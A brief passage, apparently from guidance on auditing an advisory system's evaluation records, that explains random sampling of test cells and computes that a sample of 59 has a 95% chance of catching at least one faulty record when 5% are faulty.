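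For the last question, the assessor can choose cells at random and ask for the encounter, the system's advice, the pass rule and the result for each one. If 5% of the cells have missing or faulty records, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one such cell.
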